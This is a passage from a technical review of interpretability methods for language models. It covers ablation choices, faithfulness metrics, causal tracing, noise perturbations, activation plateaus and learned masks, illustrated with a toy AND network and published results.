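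They also studied induction in a two-layer model. Induction means predicting that B will follow A because B followed A earlier in the text. The usual simple account of how attention heads do this recovered only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after they allowed information to flow along more paths, for instance by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Causal scrubbing can also pass hypotheses that leave out something important. If a model has one circuit that applies a rule of thumb and another that suppresses it, a hypothesis that omits the second circuit may score well because resampling weakens the suppression. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

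Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later commented that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to leave the field a few months later. He thinks explanations tend to score badly because they really are unimpressive. Another commenter noted that the accepted explanation of how small models do modular arithmetic does quite well on the test.

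*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests its circuits with mean ablation, and reports that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy. The paper argues that unusual activations should hurt a circuit's score much more often than they help it. This is plausible, but a circuit that passes under mean ablation may still fail that causal scrubbing condition.

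### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that a measure of a component's importance should show the best performance the model could have achieved without it. They therefore require a replacement value that carries no information about the current input and gives the lowest possible loss with the rest of the model unchanged.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can "spoof" those layers by supplying misleading information. When resampling put 0.940 into h1 on [0,1], the network output "true" because it received a value that belonged to another input. Only the harm from deletion reflects the component's importance, so they want to measure it without the harm from spoofing.

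The proof that optimal ablation gives the lowest loss considers a replacement that is random but independent of the input. The expected loss is then an average of the losses from holding the component at each possible value. An average can't be lower than its lowest term, so the best constant does at least as well. In the AND network, holding h1 at 0.598 gives 100% accuracy, and holding it at any of its other three values gives 75%. These four accuracies average 81%, which is the accuracy resampling achieved.

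The best constant contains no more information about the input than a random draw does, so any extra loss from the random draw must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore consider optimal ablation the canonical measure. The proof is sound, but it supports that conclusion only if importance means how much performance the model would lose with the most favourable replacement. In the AND network, the favourable constant removes the information in h1 but also repairs the threshold, which distorts the measurement if importance means how much the trained network relies on a component.

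Li and Janson acknowledge that importance has no exact definition and that their method may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup components in trained models are a reason to doubt that argument.

There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They first tested single components of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the other name. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of that from zeroing, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. If their argument is right, most of the damage in a typical ablation study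 comes from the replacement value.

They also compared the resulting rankings with those from counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different random names. Counterfactual ablation is probably the best of the older methods when suitable pairs of sentences can be constructed, because it changes little apart from the names. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. The choice of value therefore affects which components look important as well as how important they look.

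#### Circuits, facts and early predictions

Li and Janson then searched for circuits by keeping some of the connections between components and ablating the rest. On the IOI task, with 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. This is partly expected, because the search trained the constants along with the circuit.

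A comparison with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand is more informative. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the manual IOI circuit. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% lower loss. On a task where GPT-2 has to complete a year with a later one, the reductions were 42% under optimal ablation and 70% to 84% under the other methods. Either the manual circuits are poor, or the older methods inflate their loss through spoofing. Li and Janson favour the second explanation because the manual circuits came from careful study of the mechanisms.

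Li and Janson tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The usual technique, causal tracing, adds random noise to the subject's tokens and then restores individual parts of the model to see which bring back the answer. Li and Janson replaced the subject's tokens with a trained constant instead. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the constant and to 12.3% with noise, which leaves some information about the subject in place.

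With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson trained the constant to make recovery as high as possible, which partly explains the higher peak. The lower recovery in the middle layers is better evidence that the method locates recall more precisely, because the training favored higher recovery.

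Their last application is measuring how early a model has the information it needs for its prediction. The existing tuned lens method trains a linear map from the last token's vector at an intermediate layer to its vector at the final layer. Li and Janson instead replaced the output of every later attention layer at that position with a trained constant and let the MLPs run normally, so no further information could arrive from other tokens.

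When optimal ablation was used to read predictions from the intermediate layers of GPT-2 XL, its loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35. The tuned lens did not reach that loss even at the last layer. When the intermediate vector was changed, the predictions from optimal ablation also followed the model's own more closely than the tuned lens's did. Optimal ablation increased the accuracy gained by reading predictions from earlier layers on 12 of 15 text classification datasets when the examples in the prompt were correct, and on 11 when they were false. It suits this application well because the aim is to find out what the vector makes possible rather than what the model normally does with it.

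### The most common value

Training a constant for every component takes a lot of compute. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose peak ablation, which needs less compute and replaces an activation with its most common value. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest one.

One hypothesis is that each neuron has a default value, usually near zero, that it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Moving it away from that value adds noise to the rest of the model. For most attention neurons, the peak of the activation distribution, its mean and zero are close together. Some neurons have two peaks, however, and their mean may lie between them, at a value the neuron seldom takes.

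The researchers ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% and measured how often each model's top prediction was right. These are the percentages with half the neurons ablated:

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best form of resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B (text) | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B (text) | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large (text) | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
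| ViT Base (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three text models, though by a small margin. In the image model, the three constants were statistically indistinguishable. But with 90% of neurons ablated, zeroing left RoBERTa with the highest accuracy (11.2%, against 6.4% for peak ablation), while resampling from random tokens gave it the lowest loss.

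The poor results for resampling are only weak evidence against causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's version of the method. Pochinkov and colleagues took replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, whereas causal scrubbing takes them from other inputs in the same dataset. They also ablated neurons at random, so their results show which values disturb a model least, but not which are best for identifying important neurons.

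### Published circuits under different ablations

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. If the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model, they call it faithful. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in the replacement value, and also in whether they ablated whole components or single connections and whether they did so at every token position.

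For the IOI circuit, faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that the circuit preserves:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference in the circuit) / (logit difference in the full model)

The circuit's discoverers reported a score of 87% after replacing the activations of whole components, at the positions the circuit left out, with means from sentences containing three unrelated names. The score fell when Miller and colleagues resampled activations from those sentences instead of using means. When they ablated connections rather than components, which fits how the discoverers had specified the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

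Scores even rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. They also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can look faithful on average while matching the model badly on many individual sentences.

The sharpest change was in a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Under mean ablation, the fully ablated model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Under resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%.

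This happened because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The same restriction would make the AND network less accurate. If one replaced h1 on [1,1] only with values from inputs whose answer is "false", one draw in three would keep the right answer, instead of two in four. Miller and colleagues add that the circuit's discoverers only wanted to find where recall happens, so the zero doesn't refute their claim.

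A circuit's score is easier to interpret next to the score of the fully ablated model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds this comparison into its definition of faithfulness:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the performance measure, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. The formula corrects for the baseline, whether it is 33% or 0%, but the circuit's own score still depends on the replacement value.

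### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct circuit for a set of prompts, because the choice of ablation partly determines the task. In IOI, every prompt should be completed with a name. Zeroing the activations outside the circuit removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Replacing those activations with their mean over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

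They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, while zeroing removes the information and makes the connection seem necessary.

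Three automatic search methods that relied on resampling scored poorly when earlier researchers used the circuit from zero ablation as the right answer. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit from resampling as the right answer, and made all three methods ablate connections, each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

This explains disagreements about information that stays constant across the prompts, but not all of the variation they found. Some of it comes from poor measurement. The number of sentences used to compute a mean has nothing to do with the task, and a noisy mean is a worse estimate. A different task also doesn't explain why a circuit specified as a set of connections should be scored by a test on whole components.

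### When the choice makes a difference

Recent comparisons often find that zero and mean ablation agree. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models and measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated each circuit. The correlation between the two methods was 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits made of individual neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons. Their main conclusions held under both methods, although in two Llama models one set of neuron circuits appeared noticeably less necessary under mean ablation.

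In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3%. This difference was smaller than the variation between samples. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Replacing the outputs of the relevant heads with zeros, means or values chosen for each prompt made it return to ordinary addition every time.

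*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers an explanation for when zero and mean ablation agree. Their effects had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations were so close to zero that both methods substituted almost the same values. The correlation was 0.77 for Gemma and 0.54 for GPT-2, whose mean activations often differ significantly from zero. A researcher can therefore check the mean activations first to see whether the choice between zero and the mean is likely to matter.

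Much of the evidence that the replacement value matters comes from GPT-2, including Li and Janson's results on single components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also used GPT-2, in an experiment to identify backup heads for the IOI task. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounted for the effect of ablating heads together scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement value. The choice of which heads to ablate together therefore mattered more for identifying backup heads than the replacement value did.

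Zero and mean ablation also don't agree closely in every kind of test. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept only selected attention heads in Llama models and zeroed the others. In the 3-billion-parameter model, keeping only a comparison set of heads with relevance scores near zero preserved 69.9% of the accuracy, yet zeroing those heads lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that the 69.9% result may reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that had been interfering.

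*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found a similar dependence in methods that use gradients to estimate which components matter. Several did well when the test replaced activations with values from another input, but much worse when it replaced them with zeros. A ranking of methods from one kind of ablation may therefore not hold for another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports the effect of one fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the replacement.

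## What does adding random noise to a representation show?

Jittering keeps the activation, unlike an ablation, and adds a random number ε to it, so that g(h) = h + ε. Most papers call this noise or perturbation. The number ε usually comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ that the experimenter chooses.

The noise scale σ determines what the experiment tests. Large noise overwhelms the information in a representation, so it works as a kind of ablation. Small noise leaves most of the information intact, so the experiment measures how sensitive the output is to small changes to a real representation.

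### Jittering the AND network

Suppose we add independent noise to both hidden units of the AND network. The output O adds the two units with equal weight, so noise with standard deviation σ on each unit gives O a standard deviation of σ√2, or 0.14 when σ = 0.1. On [1,1], O is 0.08 above zero, and the noise pushes it below zero 29% of the time. On [1,0], O is 0.52 below zero, and the noise changes the answer about once in 8,000 runs.

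| Input | O without noise | Answer changes, σ = 0.1 | Answer changes, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,1] | 0.08 | 29% | 48% |
| [1,0] | −0.52 | 0.01% | 36% |
| [0,1] | −1.20 | almost never | 20% |
| [0,0] | −1.80 | almost never | 10% |

The noise in the last column is twice as large as the units' own standard deviation of 0.5 over the four inputs. Even with this much noise, the network outputs "true" 52% of the time on [1,1] and 10% on [0,0], so its output still carries some information about the input. Increasing σ removes information gradually, and no value of σ removes all of it.

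Adding the small noise measures how far a representation is from the decision boundary, where O is zero and the answer changes. We can change that distance without changing the hidden layer or any of the four answers, by lowering the threshold in the formula for O from 1.8 to 1.6. The same noise then changes the answer on [1,1] only 2% of the time, and on [1,0] 1% of the time.

Adding noise also doesn't distinguish the two units. Noise on either h1 or h2 alone changes the answer on [1,1] 21% of the time, even though optimal ablation showed that the network needs the information in h2 but not in h1.

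### Causal tracing

The best-known use of large noise is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. The method needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record the residual stream at every layer and token.
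2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and let the model continue. The right answer, "Seattle", becomes less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they corrupt the subject again but reset one vector, at one layer and token, to its value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of the restored vector is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the second run to the third. Because causal tracing measures the effect of restoring a vector, it is a form of denoising.

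Meng and colleagues set σ to three times the standard deviation of the token vectors and drew the noise ten times for each prompt. Across 1,000 facts that the model could complete, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector helped most in the last few layers at the final token, as expected since the model produces its answer there, and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. At that subject token, restoring the vector at layer 15 raised the average probability by 8.7 percentage points.

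To find which modules were responsible, they restored module outputs instead of the whole stream. Restoring one module did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring the attention modules 1.6. They also restored the stream while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before.

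From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Some prompts did not fit this pattern, such as one about who makes Windows Media Player, where the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

### Noise compared with a different subject

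Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the kind of noise by trying three alternatives, though all were still random noise. With σ equal to one standard deviation instead of three, the corrupted run was so similar to the clean one that there was little to restore. Uniform noise, and Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real token vectors, gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace.

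Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to a prompt's subject with replacing it with another real subject of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five MLP layers at a time. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they replaced the subject. The noise peak was two to five times higher, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing the tokens gave the sharper peak.

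The results also depend on how many layers are restored together. With noise, restoring three, five or ten MLP layers jointly gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Such a peak reflects the combined effect of the group, and the middle layer may have little effect alone.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms because such inputs never appeared in training. They looked for evidence in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, where attention heads called name movers copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name on average. When the researchers changed which name the prompt repeated, the heads attended to the other name in the same way. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the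 other.

The divided attention is weak evidence, because attention would also divide if the model simply lacked information about which name the prompt repeats. In a more convincing test, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of another group of heads, which the name movers depend on. When a name in the prompt had been changed, this brought back the whole preference for the right answer (1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean run). When noise had been added, it brought back only about half (0.49), so the noise must also have affected something else that the name movers depend on.

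Noise and subject replacement also remove different information. "The Colosseum" is still a landmark in a European city, so replacing the subject with it keeps that information, while noise damages it along with the landmark's identity. Restoring a vector that encodes only that the subject is a landmark could therefore raise the probability of the right answer after noise, but not after a replacement. Part of the peak at layer 16 may reflect this more general information, and that part would be a real effect but wouldn't show where the fact is stored.

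Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever possible, and using noise when no suitable replacement of the same length exists. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) compared noise with neutral words at nine points in a model, over 30 prompts. The two methods gave similar results in late layers but different results in early ones, where noise disrupted the inputs of the heads that combine the trigger's tokens. The paper's main conclusions held with both methods. The choice matters more for factual recall, since Li and Janson's trained constant also changed where recall appeared to happen.

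### Does causal tracing show where to edit a fact?

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose a layer for ROME. This method changes the weights of one MLP to make the model give a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where tracing had located them.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact and measured how well ROME could overwrite it at different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of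 the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

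Causal tracing was most useful when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject. This is almost the same situation as causal tracing, and it has little practical use. Even then, always editing an early or middle MLP layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still consider tracing a reasonable way to find where a forward pass carries information about the answer. But their results undermine using a successful edit to confirm where a fact is stored. If ROME can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is not evidence that the fact was stored there.

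Large disturbances and large causal effects can also occur in different layers. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) corrupted prompts with typos, scanning errors and words that sound alike. In the two models that passed their check on patching, the layers whose representations changed most tended to be those where restoring clean activations helped least, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Measuring how much noise disturbs each layer is therefore not a reliable way to find where the model does the task.

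### Plateaus around real activations

Small perturbations often have little effect on a language model's output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated an early activation in GPT-2 Small towards random directions, keeping its length constant. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat area around the activation an activation plateau. Activations that they had drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau around them.

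Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. They recorded the vectors A and B that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer, and ran the rest of the model from points on the line between them:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F is the rest of the model, α runs from 0 to 1, and d is how far the output has moved from the output for A. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output first stayed close to that for A, then jumped close to that for B and stayed there. For two similar prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to α. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as two stable regions in the first case and one in the second.

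They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the regions come from training and not from the architecture alone. They reported that Gemma was an exception, but later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large form gradually, becoming flatter and steeper at the edges with every layer between the change and the measurement. When they froze the outputs of the MLPs at their average over all the interpolated points, the plateaus disappeared, but freezing the attention modules had little effect. A version of the model without the usual rescaling step had almost the same plateaus.

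Researchers who use small noise to measure sensitivity assume that the output varies smoothly near the representation, so that its response to a small change predicts its response to a somewhat larger one. This assumption fails on a plateau, where the output stays the same over a range of changes. A rotation of 20 degrees may do nothing even though one of 50 degrees would change the prediction, so the lack of effect at 20 degrees doesn't show that the model ignores that direction. In the AND network, O changes in exact proportion to the noise, but the answer stays the same until O crosses zero.

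Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory called computation in superposition. The theory holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features interfere with one another and later layers have to suppress the resulting small errors. A commenter objected that a model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions should have plateaus even without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that superposition need not be the cause, but thought some form of error correction was still necessary.

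### How large should the noise be?

The effect of noise with a given σ depends on the size of the activations. If we multiply both hidden units of the AND network by 10 and divide their output weights by 10, O stays the same on every input. But noise with σ = 0.1 then has a tenth of its former effect on O, and it almost never changes the answer on [1,1], whereas before it did so 29% of the time.

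Activations in trained models differ in scale from layer to layer, so the same amount of noise can disturb one layer more than another. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) measured how much Gaussian noise a probe can tolerate at each layer of OLMo-2 1B, and late layers appeared far more robust than early ones. But the typical size of an activation, its root mean square, also grew about eightfold, from 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones. Scaling the noise to each layer's activations removed most of the difference. Comparisons within one layer don't have this problem if the scale there stays fixed.

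Rotating the vector, as Heimersheim and Mendel do, is another solution. A 40-degree rotation changes the direction of a long vector as much as that of a short one, and keeping the length constant separates the effect of direction from that of length.

### Which directions should it take?

The effect of noise also depends on how it is correlated across units. With σ = 0.1 on each unit of the AND network, adding the same random number to both units changes the answer on [1,1] 34% of the time, compared with 29% for independent noise. If one unit receives the random number and the other its negative, the two cancel and the answer never changes.

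When researchers compare shapes of noise, they should therefore keep the total amount equal. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) does this with the covariance matrix C, which lists the noise variance of each unit and how the noise on different units varies together. It multiplies C by a constant so that the variance per dimension is always the same:

tr(C) = (1/n) × (sum of the n variances on the diagonal of C)

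All three kinds of noise on the AND network have the same value, 0.01, so the differences between them come only from shape.

The simplest noise to add is isotropic, meaning it has the same variance in every direction. It is a poor baseline for language models because their activations vary much more in some directions than others. Suppose 20 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small contained most of the variation between inputs. Isotropic noise would put only 2.6% of its variance in those dimensions and the rest where activations vary little. If later layers respond weakly to those other directions, the noise will do little, and almost any direction a researcher finds interesting will seem to have an unusually large effect by comparison.

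One can instead match the noise's covariance to that of real activations. To do this, one records many activations, estimates their covariance matrix C, finds a matrix L for which LLᵀ = C, and multiplies L by a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The noise then varies most in the directions where real activations vary most. This makes no difference for the AND network, because its four inputs, if equally common, spread the hidden activations evenly in both dimensions.

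Even matched noise can make an unfair comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel found that an activation left the plateau sooner when moved towards another real activation than when moved towards a random vector with matched covariance. They took this to suggest that directions made of real features are special. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that the direction from an activation x towards a target t is t − x, which includes −x. Moving along it therefore partly deletes the original activation, whatever the target is.

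Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations, t₁ − t₂, which doesn't contain x. In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, over about two million tokens, these directions changed the output less than those containing −x. Differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors with matched covariance, and both had more effect than isotropic noise. Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he had become less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

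The new baseline also helped explain a puzzling result about sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions. Earlier experiments had shown that the small approximation error changed a model's predictions far more than isotropic noise of the same size. Compared with Lee and Heimersheim's baselines, the error's effect was generally unremarkable, although this varied between layers.

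Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to the question with a different test. They built candidate feature directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and rotated activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two. For each they recorded the angle at which the activation left its plateau, and fitted the exponent p in this formula:

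(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two directions alone, α is the angle for their mixture, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture. If the two directions are not special, p is 2, and an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions leaves the plateau at the same angle as either alone. If p is above 2, the mixture leaves the plateau at a larger angle, which is expected if the model corrects errors everywhere except along its features.

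Across six models, p was about 2.3 for the candidate features and about 2 for random directions and for the directions in which activations vary most. The result for the high-variance directions shows that large variance alone doesn't produce the effect. The effect is modest, though. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a sin α only about 5% larger than either direction alone.

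Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations still behave differently from them. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed real activations and matched random vectors through layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The real activations generally became longer from layer to layer, while the random vectors often became shorter. In each model's best layer, the change in length alone distinguished real activations from random vectors with a score between 0.965 and 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

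After more layers, the random vectors began to lengthen at a rate closer to that of real activations, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. They also found that the model pushes two real activations apart, as if a barrier separated them, but usually processes two covariance-matched random vectors as if they belonged to one region. Building vectors from a sparse autoencoder's directions doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that these vectors lack plateaus like those around real activations. A covariance-matched baseline is much fairer than an isotropic one, but a difference from it may still reflect the arrangement of real activations rather than the feature under study.

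## What does a learned mask find?

Before ablating, swapping or jittering a representation, an experimenter has to choose which parts of it to change. Testing units one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, but trying every combination is impossible in all but the smallest networks. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, studied a language model with 1,300 hidden units and found sets of about five that control the form of a verb. There are about 31 trillion ways to choose five units from 1,300, and each choice would need replacement values and a test on many sentences.

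De Cao and colleagues let gradient descent make the choice. They describe it with a mask m, a list with a 1 for each unit that the intervention changes and a 0 for each unit that it leaves alone:

ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and b holds the replacement values. Researchers call the technique differentiable masking, or differential binary masking.

### Making a yes-or-no choice learnable

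Gradient descent improves a number by checking how the loss responds when the number moves slightly. An entry that can only be 0 or 1 can't move slightly, so researchers let it take values in between during training. Suppose we swap h1 in the AND network from the source [1,1] into the base [0,1], with a mask entry m₁ for h1. Then

O = −1.20 + 0.940m₁

and the slope of 0.940 shows that raising m₁ moves the network towards "true".

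The final mask still has to be binary, because a unit that is 90% masked can pass on everything it knows at a tenth of the size. A sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, never reaches either end. Many methods therefore use the hard concrete distribution, which researchers first used for pruning networks. Each mask entry has one learned number a. At every training step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes the entry from both. With the constants in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), the calculation is:

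s = sigmoid((2/3) × log(u/(1 − u)) + a)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The second line stretches s a little beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so m is sometimes exactly 0 or exactly 1. If a is 0, this happens about 5% of the time. If a is 3, m is exactly 1 about 71% of the time. The probability that m differs from 0 changes smoothly with a, so the loss can include a penalty on the expected number of changed units.

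De Cao and colleagues wanted an intervention that makes the model prefer the wrong verb form. Their loss has three parts:

loss = Σ p(d)/p(t) + λ(N(m) − α) + KL

Here p(d) is the probability of the form the model prefers and p(t) is the probability of the other form, so the first part shrinks as the preference reverses. N(m) measures how many units the mask is expected to change, and α is the limit the researchers set on it. The multiplier λ rises during training while the mask exceeds this limit. The last part is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the model's predictions at all positions close to the original ones.

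After training, De Cao and colleagues set every mask entry with an expected value above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. This rounding can change the result. On the same pair of inputs in the AND network, swapping h1 fully and h2 by 70% gives O = −0.02 and "false", but rounding 0.7 up to 1 gives 0.08 and "true". The researchers therefore add a constraint that discourages values strictly between 0 and 1.

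Gradient descent doesn't always find the best mask. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) tested a small sentiment classifier on sentences of up to 25 words, comparing learned masks over the words with an exhaustive search. The learned mask was optimal for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, an older technique that samples masks at random and favours those that score well.

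### Masks over weights

A mask can select the weights of a network instead of its activations. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network and learned which weights it needs for one part of its task, setting the others to zero. They used binary masks during training as well, because a continuous mask could rescale the weights and change what the network computes. The forward pass used zeros and ones, while the backward pass used the gradient of the continuous values underlying them. A penalty pushed each weight towards removal unless the task needed it.

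In one experiment, a network received four two-digit numbers a, b, c and d and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The two sums use separate input and output units but need the same operation, so an efficient network could use one adder for both. Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on a + b and another on c + d. They also inverted each mask to remove exactly the weights it had kept. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, for a feedforward network and an LSTM, which processes its input in steps and carries a memory forward.

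| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

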